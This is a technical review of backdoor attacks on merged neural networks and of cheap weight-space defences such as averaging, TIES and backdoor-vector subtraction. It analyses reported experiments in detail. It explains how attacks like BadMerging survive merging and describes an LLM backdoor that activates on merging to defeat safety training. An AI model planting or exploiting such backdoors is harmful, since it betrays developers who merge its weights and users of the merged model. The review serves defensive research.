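# Low-cost weight-space defences against backdoors in model merging

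## How merging works and how a backdoor gets into a merged model

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In its basic form it needs no further training and none of the original training data, so it uses fewer resources than keeping a separate model for every task or training one model on everything at once. But the models often come from public repositories, and the person merging them cannot see how their makers trained them. A contributor can train a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, into one model, and the merged model can inherit it. Some proposed defences use the same arithmetic as merging and add little work for the person doing it, but researchers disagree about whether they do enough.

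### Task vectors and the merge formula

Each contributor to a merge takes the same pre-trained model and trains it further on a dataset for some task (fine-tuning). Much of the research on backdoors in merging uses CLIP, a pre-trained image classifier. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, its text encoder does the same for the name of each class, and the model picks the class whose vector is closest to the picture's. Contributors normally fine-tune only the image encoder. Because the text encoder stays the same, every fine-tuned copy represents "stop sign" by the same vector, and the merged model can sort pictures into any list of classes.

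The arithmetic comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They defined a task vector as the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, one weight at a time: $\Delta\theta_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. To merge, one adds the task vectors together, shrinks the sum, and puts it back on top of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda \sum_i \Delta\theta_i$$

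The number $\lambda$ is the merging coefficient. The following example applies the formula to two models fine-tuned from a toy base model with three weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Task vector of A | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Task vector of B | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sum of task vectors | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
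| Merged model, λ = 0.3 | 0.59 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Merged model, λ = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0 | 1.00 |

With λ = 0.5, the result is the average of A and B. The two task vectors have opposite signs in the third weight, so they cancel there.

Adding a single task vector with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. With several task vectors, people usually use a smaller λ, either a fixed 0.3 regardless of the number of models, which suits models from different domains, or 1/N for N models, which is simple averaging. Ilharco and colleagues picked λ by checking accuracy on held-out data. The formula in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives each task vector its own coefficient $\lambda_i$, and other methods set a coefficient per layer or trim conflicting entries before adding. All of these methods still add a weighted sum to the base model.

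Ilharco and colleagues found that adding two image-classification task vectors gave a model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models. With all eight of their tasks in one model, the best figure was 91.2%. Subtracting task vectors from CLIP's large ViT-L/14 version reduced average accuracy on the tasks they wanted to remove from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, an unrelated control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had much less effect. These results suggest that a defender might treat a backdoor as one more task and subtract it, but Ilharco and colleagues had the exact vector for what they wanted to remove, and a defender does not.

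Models can be merged within a single task or across several. In single-task merging, every contributor fine-tunes on the same task with different random seeds or settings, and the aim is a model better than any one of them. In multi-task merging, each contributor brings a different task, and the aim is a model that can do them all. Task vectors for different tasks are almost at right angles to each other. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi et al., 2024) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński et al., 2025) measured about 0.55 for models tuned on the same task. The attacker's vector therefore overlaps with the other contributors' vectors much more in a single-task merge than in a multi-task one. Single-task merging can also use a smaller coefficient. Averaging ten models gives λ = 0.1, a third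 of the usual multi-task value. For these reasons, *Backdoor Vectors* treats single-task merging as the harder setting for an attacker.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

The standard early example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a classifier of US traffic signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, was on it. The sticker is the trigger, the input pattern that activates the hidden behaviour. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model and tests it on held-out data before accepting it. The backdoored model would pass that test because it lost less than 1% of its accuracy on images without a trigger. Further training did not reliably remove the backdoor. After Gu and colleagues retrained the US model to recognise Swedish signs, it still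 performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

Two numbers describe an attack. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the class the attacker chose. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger; some papers call this "backdoored accuracy" when the merge contains a backdoored model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' standard experiments, a merge of six models without backdoors had a clean accuracy of 76.51%. With one backdoored model among the six, clean accuracy was 76.39%, a difference too small to notice, and the ASR was 98.14%. A merge with no attack assigned 0.18% of triggered images to the target class.

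A defence has to bring the ASR down towards that last figure without reducing clean accuracy. In multi-task experiments, the reported clean accuracy is normally an average over all the merged tasks, so a defence that lowers accuracy by six points on one task out of six lowers the reported figure by only one point.

### What the attacker and the defender know

Zhang and colleagues assume that one contributor is malicious and the rest are honest. The attacker has a dataset for one task and the base model's weights, which anyone needs to fine-tune it. The attacker does not know which other models, method or coefficients the merger will use. The attacker can only publish an accurate model and wait for someone to merge it, or join a group of companies that pool their models.

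The attacker's target class can belong to a task other than the attacker's own. Someone who contributes a model for CIFAR100, a dataset of small everyday pictures, can aim to make the merged model read any triggered traffic sign as a stop sign, even though CIFAR100 has no traffic signs. This is possible because all the copies share a text encoder, so "stop sign" has the same vector in each. Zhang and colleagues call this an off-task attack. In the same six-model setting, with a model of car as the target class, the attack reached an ASR of 96.28%.

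The defender is the person doing the merging. Pawlak and colleagues assume that the defender holds all the submitted models and chooses the merging method and coefficients, but does not know whether any model is backdoored, what the trigger or target class is, or what data the models were trained on. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, keep most of these assumptions but also give the defender a "shadow dataset" to train on. Needing this extra data and training makes a defence meaningfully more demanding.

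Zhu and colleagues also write the attacker's task vector as a sum:

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{adv}} = \Delta\theta_{\text{clean}} + \Delta\theta_{b}$$

The weight change from fine-tuning a backdoored model is the sum of two parts, ordinary learning of the task and the backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues call the second part a backdoor vector and compute it by subtracting the weights of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task from those of the backdoored model. Researchers can do this because they train both models themselves. The defender receives only the sum and can't tell the parts separately, so they have to shrink the backdoor part without knowing where it is, guess its direction, or find a way to train it out.

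### Injected and inherent triggers

The BadNets sticker is an injected trigger, a fixed pattern that has no special effect on the base model and works only because someone trained a model to respond to it. Another common example is a white square in the corner of the picture.

Merging weakens backdoors of this sort. Zhang and colleagues merged a CIFAR100 model containing a BadNets backdoor with five clean models at λ = 0.3, and the ASR fell from 100% to 4.99%. When the attacker's task was ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the merged model's ASR was 1.09%. They also tried four existing attacks across five merging methods, and none achieved an ASR above 30%. The toy model above shows why. Suppose A's maker had also trained in a backdoor that raised the third weight by 0.20. At λ = 0.3, only 0.06 of that increase reaches the merged model, and in an average of ten models, only 0.02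 does.

An inherent trigger is a pattern optimised against the base model to exploit a weakness already there. It appeals to attackers because the merge coefficient λ scales the task vectors but not $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, which enters every merge at full strength. Lowering λ therefore does not reduce the base model's contribution to the attack.

BadMerging, the attack Zhang and colleagues' paper is named after, combines the two ideas. The attacker uses a pattern of the inherent kind and also trains the contributed model to respond to it, so the backdoor works whether the coefficient is small or large. BadMerging reached 98.14% and 99.98% in the experiments where BadNets reached 4.99% and 1.09%. LoBAM, a later attack from Yin and colleagues (2024), has the same goal but uses low-rank adapters, small add-on weight matrices that take less compute to train than the whole model.

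Pawlak and colleagues attribute most of the vulnerability to the base model. They merged only clean models and found that inherent triggers still worked on the result, while injected triggers had no effect. Zhang and colleagues' optimised pattern fooled a merge of five clean models 96.44% of the time on the attacker's task, although none of the five had been fine-tuned for that task. When they added a sixth model, fine-tuned on the task without the backdoor training, the pattern's success rate dropped to 18.2%. Clean fine-tuning on a task therefore seems to repair much of the base model's weakness on that task, so the attacker needs to contribute a model that preserves the weakness. The attack relies on both this weakness and the trained backdoor.

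The two teams also report different results for BadMerging in single-task merges. Zhang and colleagues found that its ASR stays above 90% as the number of merged models grows. Pawlak and colleagues, averaging ten models, got 84.01% on ImageNet100 but only 27.29% on CIFAR100, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. They averaged over five target classes, which on CIFAR100 were all aquatic mammals, whereas Zhang and colleagues' default target there was "aquarium fish". The triggers may also differ, because Zhang and colleagues' procedure for single-task merges tunes the pattern against a clean fine-tuned model, while Pawlak and colleagues describe theirs as tuned against the base model. Neither paper establishes which of these differences matters. The gap affects how to read defence results, because a defence has far less to remove when the ASR starts at 27% than when it starts at 98%.

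### How older defences fared in 2024

Backdoor defences existed long before attacks on model merging. Zhang and colleagues tested four of them against BadMerging and concluded that none was effective.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images of other classes to that class. A backdoor should act as a shortcut, so the attacker's class should need a much smaller pattern than the rest. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the method's anomaly index as the deviation of the smallest pattern's size divided by the median absolute deviation across classes, with a normalising constant. The method flags a model as backdoored if the index is above 2. Zhang and colleagues' backdoored models averaged 1.2. In one ImageNet100 comparison,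 the backdoored merged model scored 0.94 and the clean one 1.48, even though a backdoor should raise the index.

One possible reason is that small patterns that work as triggers are not rare. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse could find a highly successful trigger for any class on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including classes without a backdoor; for the class "airplane", the pattern it recovered looked like an airplane. If every class has a natural trigger like this, a backdoor built on one will not stand out. For BadMerging this is a guess, since none of these papers tested it.

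MM-BD, a newer detector, estimates the maximum margin for each class, which is roughly how strongly the model can be pushed to favour that class over the others, and looks for an outlier. It flags a backdoor when the p-value is below 0.05. The backdoored merges had p-values between 0.34 and 0.71.

Fine-Pruning is meant to repair a model by deleting neurons that contribute little to its normal task, which are assumed to hold the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tested it under the favourable assumption that the defender already knew the model was backdoored. When they pruned the merged model until its accuracy on the target task was below 50%, the ASR fell by only about 11% for CIFAR100 and 0.7% for ImageNet100. Pruning the attacker's model before the merge did no better.

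Scale-Up screens incoming pictures without changing the model, so the backdoor remains. It compares the model's predictions on altered copies of each picture. With the threshold set so that 90% of clean pictures passed, it missed 43.5% of the triggered ones on average, the best result of the four.

None of these methods uses the fact that, in merging, the defender has several models from the same base and sets the coefficients. Later work does, and it takes three positions. The first is that averaging is enough, because mixing a bad model with others already weakens its backdoor. Arora and colleagues (2024) called this a "free lunch". The second is that subtraction is enough. Pawlak and colleagues propose Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS), in which the defender makes a backdoor vector of their own and subtracts it from the merge. The third, held by Zhu and colleagues, is that the defender has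 to train to separate backdoor weights from task weights, because the two are too entangled for direct arithmetic to remove one without harming the other.

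## The view that averaging already weakens backdoors

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, argued for averaging as a defence for language models. They recommended that someone who has downloaded a model they don't fully trust find a few more models for the same task, average all the weights and use the result. The other models can contain backdoors too, as long as the backdoors are different from one another.

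### The "free lunch" experiments

Most of the experiments used BERT-Base, a small language model, fine-tuned on one of four tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a post is offensive (OLID), what a news story is about (AG News) and whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). Arora and colleagues built backdoors into these models by altering 20% of the training examples, with five kinds of trigger. BadNet inserts rare strings of letters and InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence. Syntactic rephrases the text with an unusual grammatical structure, LWS swaps words for synonyms, and BITE adds words associated with the target label. On SST-2, all five backdoors targeted the label "negative".

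The SST-2 results, as attack success rates in per cent, were as follows.

| Models in the average | BadNet | InsertSent | Syntactic | LWS | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 81.5 |
| Backdoored model and one clean model | 59.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| All five backdoored models | 17.3 | 4.0 | 20.6 | 37.2 | 48.6 |
| All five and one clean model | 12.7 | 3.9 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 47.5 |
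| Clean model alone | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 |

Merging with one clean model weakens backdoors, but every attack still succeeds at least a third of the time. Surprisingly, merging with four models that have backdoors of their own weakens the attacks more.

The last row shows the lowest ASR one can reasonably expect. Even without a backdoor, a clean model can be misled by the altered text, and with only two classes, any mistake on a triggered review counts as a success for the attacker. BITE's 47.5% therefore looks much worse than it is, because it is only six points above what a clean model would give.

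Averaging all six models cut the mean attack success rate over the five attacks from 95.0% to 23.1% on SST-2, from 96.8% to 50.5% on OLID, from 91.0% to 2.8% on AG News and from 98.9% to 26.5% on QNLI. The clean model's rates on the same tasks were 18.4%, 42.4%, 2.1% and 15.4%. Clean accuracy rose slightly on three tasks and fell by 0.6 points on QNLI, hence the term "free lunch".

Arora and colleagues compared averaging with four existing defences. ABL and Z-Defense work on the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have. ONION deletes suspicious words from each input, and DAN uses the model's internal representations to pick out poisoned inputs. The mean ASR over all four tasks was 79% with ONION, 60% with ABL, 43% with Z-Defense, 26% with averaging and 20% with DAN. The paper's claim that averaging consistently outperforms the alternatives is therefore too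 strong. DAN did clearly better on OLID and QNLI, with an ASR of 3.2% on QNLI against 26.5% for averaging. Arora and colleagues fairly object that using DAN requires knowing how many of the inputs are poisoned, which a defender would rarely know.

The effect also appeared in larger models. With RoBERTa-Large, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, averaging reduced the success rate of the BadNet attack on SST-2 to between 5% and 8%. In a text-generation test, backdoored models from a public detection competition produced the attacker's chosen string 98.5% of the time, and averaging with a clean model cut this to 2%. This time, averaging lost some of the clean model's accuracy. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the average scored 53.0%, compared with 57.0% for the clean model and 45.3% for the backdoored one. A defender who knew which model was clean would therefore have done better to use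 it alone.

### Why a backdoor shrinks in an average

Averaging N models means setting λ = 1/N in the merge formula. With the attacker's task vector split into a clean part and a backdoor part, as Zhu and colleagues do, and only one malicious contributor among the N, the average becomes

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta\theta_{\text{clean},i} + \frac{1}{N}\Delta\theta_b$$

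Averaging divides both the clean and backdoor parts by N, but the backdoor fades while the accuracy stays because the sum has N clean parts and only one backdoor part. When all the models learned the same task, their clean parts point in partly the same direction and reinforce each other, which counteracts the division.

Pawlak and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.55 between same-task vectors, which allows a rough estimate of the effect. If ten such vectors have equal length, their average keeps $\sqrt{(1 + 9 \times 0.55)/10} \approx 0.77$ of the length of one vector, while the backdoor part keeps 0.10 of its length. Relative to what the model has learned about its task, the backdoor is about an eighth of its former size.

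Arora and colleagues describe this dilution more loosely, saying that the backdoor pattern becomes "a minority". The dilution also explains why their five backdoored models could clean each other. Each trigger was present in only one model, so averaging reduced each backdoor to a fifth or a sixth of its size. If two of the N models had carried the same backdoor, averaging would have reduced it only to 2/N.

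Averaging shrinks the weight change that carries the backdoor, but the attack success rate (ASR) need not fall in proportion. A backdoor works whenever the trigger raises the target class's score above all the others, and a weight change a third of its original size may still be enough to do this.

Training length also affects how well averaging weakens a backdoor. Arora and colleagues trained clean and backdoored models for three, six or nine passes through the data and merged them in pairs. The highest ASR, 67.3%, came from merging a nine-pass backdoored model with a three-pass clean one. A likely reason is that longer training moves the weights further from the base model, so half of the attacker's change outweighs half of the clean model's. Merging more models seems to solve this problem, since the ASR stayed close to the clean model's in 200 random mixtures of all six models.

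### A language-model test from October 2026

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*, tested averaging against a more recent kind of backdoor, which makes a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger. The backdoor stays inactive until someone merges the contributed model with others. Here the ASR is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model answers without using any phrase from a list of refusals.

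| Models in the average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient (1/N) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| ASR (%) | 91.67 | 87.5 | 16.67 | 4.17 | 0 | 0 |

The ASR barely changes between two models and three, then drops sharply at four. A backdoor that needs some minimum strength to work would produce this pattern. None of the averaged models answered a harmful request without the trigger. The test did not measure how well they did at ordinary tasks, so any loss of performance from a six-way average is unknown.

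Chen and colleagues evaluated on a small test set of 120 held-out requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The percentages correspond to 110, 105, 20, 5, 0 and 0 successes out of 120. These counts are all multiples of five, so the percentages would fit a test on only 24 requests equally well. The difference matters most for the zeros, because no successes in 120 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, while no successes in 24 is compatible with a rate of up to about 12%. The drop between three and four models is far too large to be due to sampling error at either sample size.

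To separate the effect of the number of models from that of the coefficient, Chen and colleagues also merged two to seven models built on Qwen-3.5-9B with λ fixed at 1.0. The ASR stayed between 93% and 96%. Adding models weakened this attack only if the coefficient also fell. The six-model merge also answered 24% of harmful requests that had no trigger, and the seven-model merge answered 92.5%, so by then merging alone had broken the model's safety training. Chen and colleagues defend λ = 1.0 as realistic because developers often add one new model at a time to an existing merge.

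### Backdoors that survive dilution

The evidence so far suggests that averaging weakens backdoors when there are enough models and the coefficient is small. The contrary results come from experiments in which Pawlak and colleagues merged image classifiers without any defence. They used the BadNets and BadMerging attacks, with CIFAR100 or ImageNet100 as the attacker's task. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

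| Merge | λ | BadNets, CIFAR100 | BadNets, ImageNet100 | BadMerging, CIFAR100 | BadMerging, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, one task | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 27.29 | 84.01 |
| Six models, one task | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 34.94 | 96.95 |
| Six models, six tasks | 0.2 | 2.04 | 0.67 | 99.92 | 99.89 |

Arora and colleagues are right that averaging weakens BadNets. Averaging ten models leaves no backdoor worth removing, and even in the multi-task merge the attack success rate (ASR) is at most about 2%. But BadMerging still reaches an ASR of 84% on ImageNet100 when the attacker's contribution is scaled to a tenth of its original size. Going from six models to ten, and from λ = 0.2 to 0.1, lowered that ASR by only 13 points. On CIFAR100 it fell by about 8 points, with standard deviations of 12 and 15, so the difference may not be real.

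The last two rows are the most informative for the dilution argument. Both merges have six models and λ = 0.2, so they scale the backdoor part by the same factor, yet the CIFAR100 figure is 34.94% in one and 99.92% in the other. The coefficient alone cannot explain this gap. The merges differ in how the other five contributors were trained. They fine-tuned on the attacker's task only in the single-task merge, which repaired some of the base model's weakness on that task. In multi-task merges of clean models alone, Pawlak and colleagues found that inherent triggers did not weaken as more models joined.

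Another of Arora and colleagues' experiments shows that how much averaging weakens an ordinary backdoor also depends on the other models in the average. They averaged a backdoored SST-2 model with a single clean model trained on a different set of reviews, using a coefficient of 1/2 each time. Against the InsertSent backdoor, a partner trained on Amazon reviews brought the ASR down to 23.9%, one trained on Yelp reviews to 72.9%, and one trained on IMDB film reviews only to 99.4%. SST-2 also consists of film reviews, so training on a similar subject evidently doesn't guarantee that a partner will help. Adding all three partners at once brought the ASR down to 5.1%, with a clean accuracy of about 91%, so a defender who can't predict which partner will help can at least use several.

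In a multi-task merge, the defender also can't keep lowering the coefficient, because each task now appears only once in the sum, like the backdoor, and shrinks at the same rate. Pawlak and colleagues' six-task merges had a clean accuracy of about 67% at λ = 0.2, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported 76.5% for a six-model merge at λ = 0.3. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but accuracy is lower at the smaller coefficient, as the formula predicts. The defender would damage the tasks before removing the backdoor, whose attack success rate is still 99.9%.

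Not every image model is this vulnerable. The results above are for ViT-B-32, the smallest image encoder that Pawlak and colleagues tried. When they averaged ten same-task models with the larger ViT-L-14, BadMerging's ASR was 0.10% on CIFAR100 and 0.27% on ImageNet100, no better than BadNets. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, it was 11.03% and 3.97%. They suspect that the trigger's size is responsible. The 22-by-22-pixel trigger fits inside one of the 32-pixel squares into which ViT-B-32 divides an image, but not inside ViT-L-14's 14-pixel squares. That guess doesn't obviously cover ConvNeXt. These results mean that the case against averaging rests heavily on one encoder, at least for single-task merges and for attacks that nobody has strengthened in advance.

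### Whether the merging rule matters

A defender might hope that a more selective rule than averaging would filter the backdoor out. The usual candidate is TIES, which is meant to stop models from interfering with one another. It first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. Then, for each weight, it adds up the remaining positive and negative changes separately and picks the sign with the larger total. Finally, the standard version averages only the changes with that sign.

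Trimming small changes and resolving sign conflicts before averaging can help or hurt the attacker. Suppose the attacker's model raises a weight by 0.20 and the other nine models barely change it. Trimming removes their small changes, so the average includes only the attacker's model and the full 0.20 survives. Plain averaging would have left about 0.02. But if the other nine models each lower the weight by 0.05 and these changes survive trimming, the negative changes total 0.45 against the attacker's 0.20, so the merge discards the attacker's change.

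Pawlak and colleagues found mixed results for TIES. With ten same-task models, it raised BadMerging's ASR on CIFAR100 from 27.29% under plain task arithmetic to 58.20%, but lowered it on ImageNet100 from 84.01% to 67.36%. The increase on CIFAR100 is more trustworthy, because the ImageNet100 figure has a standard deviation of 18 points, about as large as the improvement. TIES also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR100 by two points. The ASR for BadNets stayed below 0.3% on both datasets.

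Arora and colleagues found almost no difference between merging methods on SST-2, where the mean attack success rate was 22.8% with TIES, 23.1% with plain averaging and 23.5% with Fisher merging, which gives more weight to the parameters that matter most to each model. When the partner models were trained on other datasets, TIES did worse than averaging.

The largest gap between task arithmetic and TIES appears in Chen and colleagues' tests of an older attack, Merge Hijacking, which they adapted for comparison. On Llama-3.1-8B with one clean partner, its ASR was 93.33% with task arithmetic and 92.50% with TIES. Adding a second clean partner reduced the ASR to 6.67% with task arithmetic but only to 91.67% with TIES. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern. The attack enlarges the backdoor's weight changes, and trimming keeps large changes, so the attacker's change may survive because trimming has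 removed everyone else's. On this evidence, a defender has no good reason to choose TIES for security.

### What averaging takes for granted

A small coefficient is easy to get when ten people have fine-tuned the same model for the same purpose, but harder in the merges people often make, with two or three models or a coefficient chosen to preserve each model's skills. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that all the models must have the same architecture and produce the same kind of output, so a sentiment classifier must be merged with other sentiment classifiers. This excludes multi-task merging, where BadMerging is most effective.

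The 1/N argument also depends on the contributors being independent. Zhu and colleagues point out that people on open platforms often download a model, fine-tune it and upload it again. If several contributors started from the same compromised copy, their models could all carry the same backdoor. The backdoor parts would then add up across the merge as the task parts do, and more contributors would offer little protection. Arora and colleagues' mixtures of five backdoored models do not test this, because each model had a different trigger. Even different triggers may produce related weight changes if they exploit the same weakness in the base model.

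## Subtracting a backdoor vector made by the defender

The BadMerging attack often survives averaging. To counter it, Pawlak and colleagues propose Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS), in which the defender makes a backdoor vector (BV) and subtracts it. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so the two backdoors will differ. Subtraction can help only if both change the weights in partly the same way.

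### The procedure

The defender needs the base model and a labelled dataset, which doesn't have to be one that any contributor used. There are four steps.

1. Fine-tune the base model on the dataset in the ordinary way. This gives a clean model with weights $\theta_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Fine-tune the base model on the same dataset again, this time with a simple known trigger, such as a white square in the corner of the picture. The model learns to assign any picture with the square to one chosen class. Its weights are $\theta_{\square}$.
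3. Subtract the clean weights from the backdoored ones to get the defender's backdoor vector, $BV_{\square} = \theta_{\square} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$.
4. Multiply this vector by the subtraction strength, $\lambda_{\text{IBVS}}$, and subtract it while merging the contributors' models.

Added to the usual merge formula, this gives

$$\theta_{\text{defended}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda \sum_i \Delta\theta_i - \lambda_{\text{IBVS}}\, BV_{\square}$$

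The defender subtracts the vector from the merged model, so the defender does not need to know which contributor is malicious, or whether any of them is.

A white square is an injected trigger, while the attacks that survive merging use inherent triggers. Pawlak and colleagues still expected the square to work because, in their tests, adding an injected-trigger vector to a model strengthened an inherent-trigger attack. Subtracting such a vector should therefore weaken the attack. An injected trigger is also easier to make, since the defender doesn't have to optimise a pattern against the base model.

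Pawlak and colleagues write that the defender can use any dataset, but they do not say which one they used to make the vectors in their own experiments. If they made the defender's vector from the same dataset the attacker used, their results would be better than a real defender should expect, because they found that backdoors from different tasks reinforce each other less than backdoors from the same task.

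### Whether the merging coefficient also scales the subtraction

Pawlak and colleagues describe the subtraction in words and give no formula, so the equation above is a reconstruction. The uncertain part is whether λ, which multiplies the contributors' task vectors, also multiplies the defender's vector. In that case the equation would be

$$\theta_{\text{defended}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda \Big( \sum_i \Delta\theta_i - \lambda_{\text{IBVS}}\, BV_{\square} \Big)$$

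Whether λ scales the subtraction makes a tenfold difference in a ten-model average, where λ = 0.1. With a subtraction strength of 0.5, the defender would remove half of the backdoor vector if λ doesn't scale it, and only a twentieth if λ does. Anyone reproducing the defence needs to know which is right. In an appendix, Pawlak and colleagues call $\lambda_{\text{IBVS}}$ a "defense merging coefficient", which suggests a separate coefficient but doesn't settle the question. The code might, but it does not appear to be public.

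The reported accuracy figures are some indirect evidence that λ does not scale the subtraction. The ten-model CIFAR100 merge included a tenth of the attacker's backdoor vector, and its clean accuracy was 89.74%, compared with 89.70% for a merge without an attacker. Subtracting the defender's vector at strength 0.5 then lowered accuracy by 0.68 points. If λ also scaled the subtraction, removing a twentieth of the defender's vector would have noticeably reduced accuracy, even though adding a tenth of the attacker's did not. That seems unlikely, but it is possible, since the two vectors point in different directions and subtracting a backdoor vector could do more harm than adding one.

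### What the subtraction does to the weights

An invented example shows the benefit and the drawback of the subtraction. Suppose the attacker's backdoor vector has length 1 and the merge contains 0.1 of it, as an average of ten models would. The defender's vector also has length 1, and its cosine similarity to the attacker's is 0.2. It therefore has a component of 0.2 along the attacker's vector and a component of $\sqrt{1 - 0.2^2} \approx 0.98$ at right angles to it.

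The defender now subtracts 0.3 times this vector. This reduces the backdoor component of the merge by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, from 0.10 to 0.04, removing more than half of it. The subtraction also makes a much larger change to the weights that is unrelated to the attacker's backdoor, of size 0.3 × 0.98 ≈ 0.29.

In general, if the merge holds an amount $a$ of the attacker's vector, the cosine is $c$ and the defender subtracts an amount $s$, then

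$$\text{backdoor left} = a - sc, \qquad \text{unrelated change} = s\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

Removing the whole backdoor component takes $s = a/c$. For $a = 0.1$, the cost depends on the cosine as follows.

| Cosine between the two vectors | Amount to subtract | Unrelated change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

Subtracting more than this amount pushes the backdoor component below zero and adds further unrelated change for no clear benefit. The defender can't measure $c$ or $a$, and so can't use them to decide where to stop.

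Averaging 25 models instead of ten would also have reduced the backdoor component to 0.04, without any unrelated change. Subtraction is therefore most attractive when the defender can't find more models for the same task.

The unrelated change has at least two sources. One is specific to the defender's backdoor, such as recognising a white square and connecting it to the defender's chosen class. Another is ordinary variation between training runs, since two clean models fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds end up with different weights. If their task vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.55, roughly the value that Pawlak and colleagues measured, the difference between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.55} \approx 0.95$ times as long as either one. A defender who trains the clean and backdoored models with different seeds would subtract all of that variation too. Using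 the same seed and the same order of training examples should reduce it, but Pawlak and colleagues do not discuss this choice.

Unrelated change isn't necessarily harmful. Ilharco and colleagues' random vectors had much less effect on CLIP than task vectors did, so a network's weights can move a good deal in directions that don't matter to its tasks without much harm. Pawlak and colleagues also suggest that the clean task vectors in the merge restore some of the accuracy lost through subtraction. Experiments are needed to show whether either effect is enough.

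### Results against ordinary BadMerging

Pawlak and colleagues tested IBVS on their ten-model, single-task merges with ViT-B/32. They tried two defender triggers, the white square and a pattern taken from BadNets. The figures are percentages, with standard deviations where the researchers reported them.

| Subtraction strength | Defender's trigger | ASR, CIFAR100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR100 | ASR, ImageNet100 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet100 |
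|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | None | 27.29 ± 12.14 | 89.74 ± 0.04 | 84.01 ± 7.83 | 85.91 ± 0.04 |
| 0.1 | White square | 25.60 | 89.82 | 78.84 | 85.93 |
| 0.1 | BadNets pattern | 23.55 | 89.77 | 78.59 | 85.88 |
| 0.3 | White square | 20.65 | 89.58 | 66.83 | 85.53 |
| 0.3 | BadNets pattern | 16.56 | 89.57 | 65.26 | 85.61 |
| 0.5 | Not stated | 11.10 ± 8.96 | 89.06 ± 0.11 | 50.74 ± 17.35 | 85.20 ± 0.12 |

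At strength 0.5, the ASR fell by 16 points on CIFAR100 and 33 on ImageNet100, while clean accuracy fell by 0.68 and 0.71 points. Many people would accept that loss of accuracy if it made the model safe, but on ImageNet100 the model still assigns half of the triggered images to the attacker's class. The CIFAR100 result looks better mainly because the attack was much weaker there before the subtraction.

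The standard deviations are large because the attack works better for some target classes than for others. If they describe the spread over the experiment's five target classes, and one treats the defended and undefended merges as independent samples, the drop is about 2.4 standard errors on CIFAR100 and 3.9 on ImageNet100. Both drops are probably real. The same target classes appear in both conditions, so comparing class by class would be more precise, but the tables contain only averages. A standard deviation of 17 points around a mean of 51% implies that the attack still succeeds well over half the time for some classes.

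The ASR falls fairly steadily as the subtraction gets stronger. On ImageNet100, each additional 0.1 of strength removes between 5 and 8 points, and if this continued, stopping the attack would take a strength somewhat above 1. Accuracy falls faster at higher strengths. On CIFAR100, the model loses less than 0.2 points between strengths 0 and 0.3, and another 0.5 between 0.3 and 0.5. Pawlak and colleagues report no merges with a strength above 0.5, so their results don't show how much accuracy the model would lose if the whole backdoor were removed.

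They point out that a strength of 0.1 lowers the ASR without any loss of accuracy. This is true of ordinary BadMerging, but the ASR falls by only 2 to 4 points on CIFAR100 and about 5 on ImageNet100, which would make little difference to anyone relying on the model.

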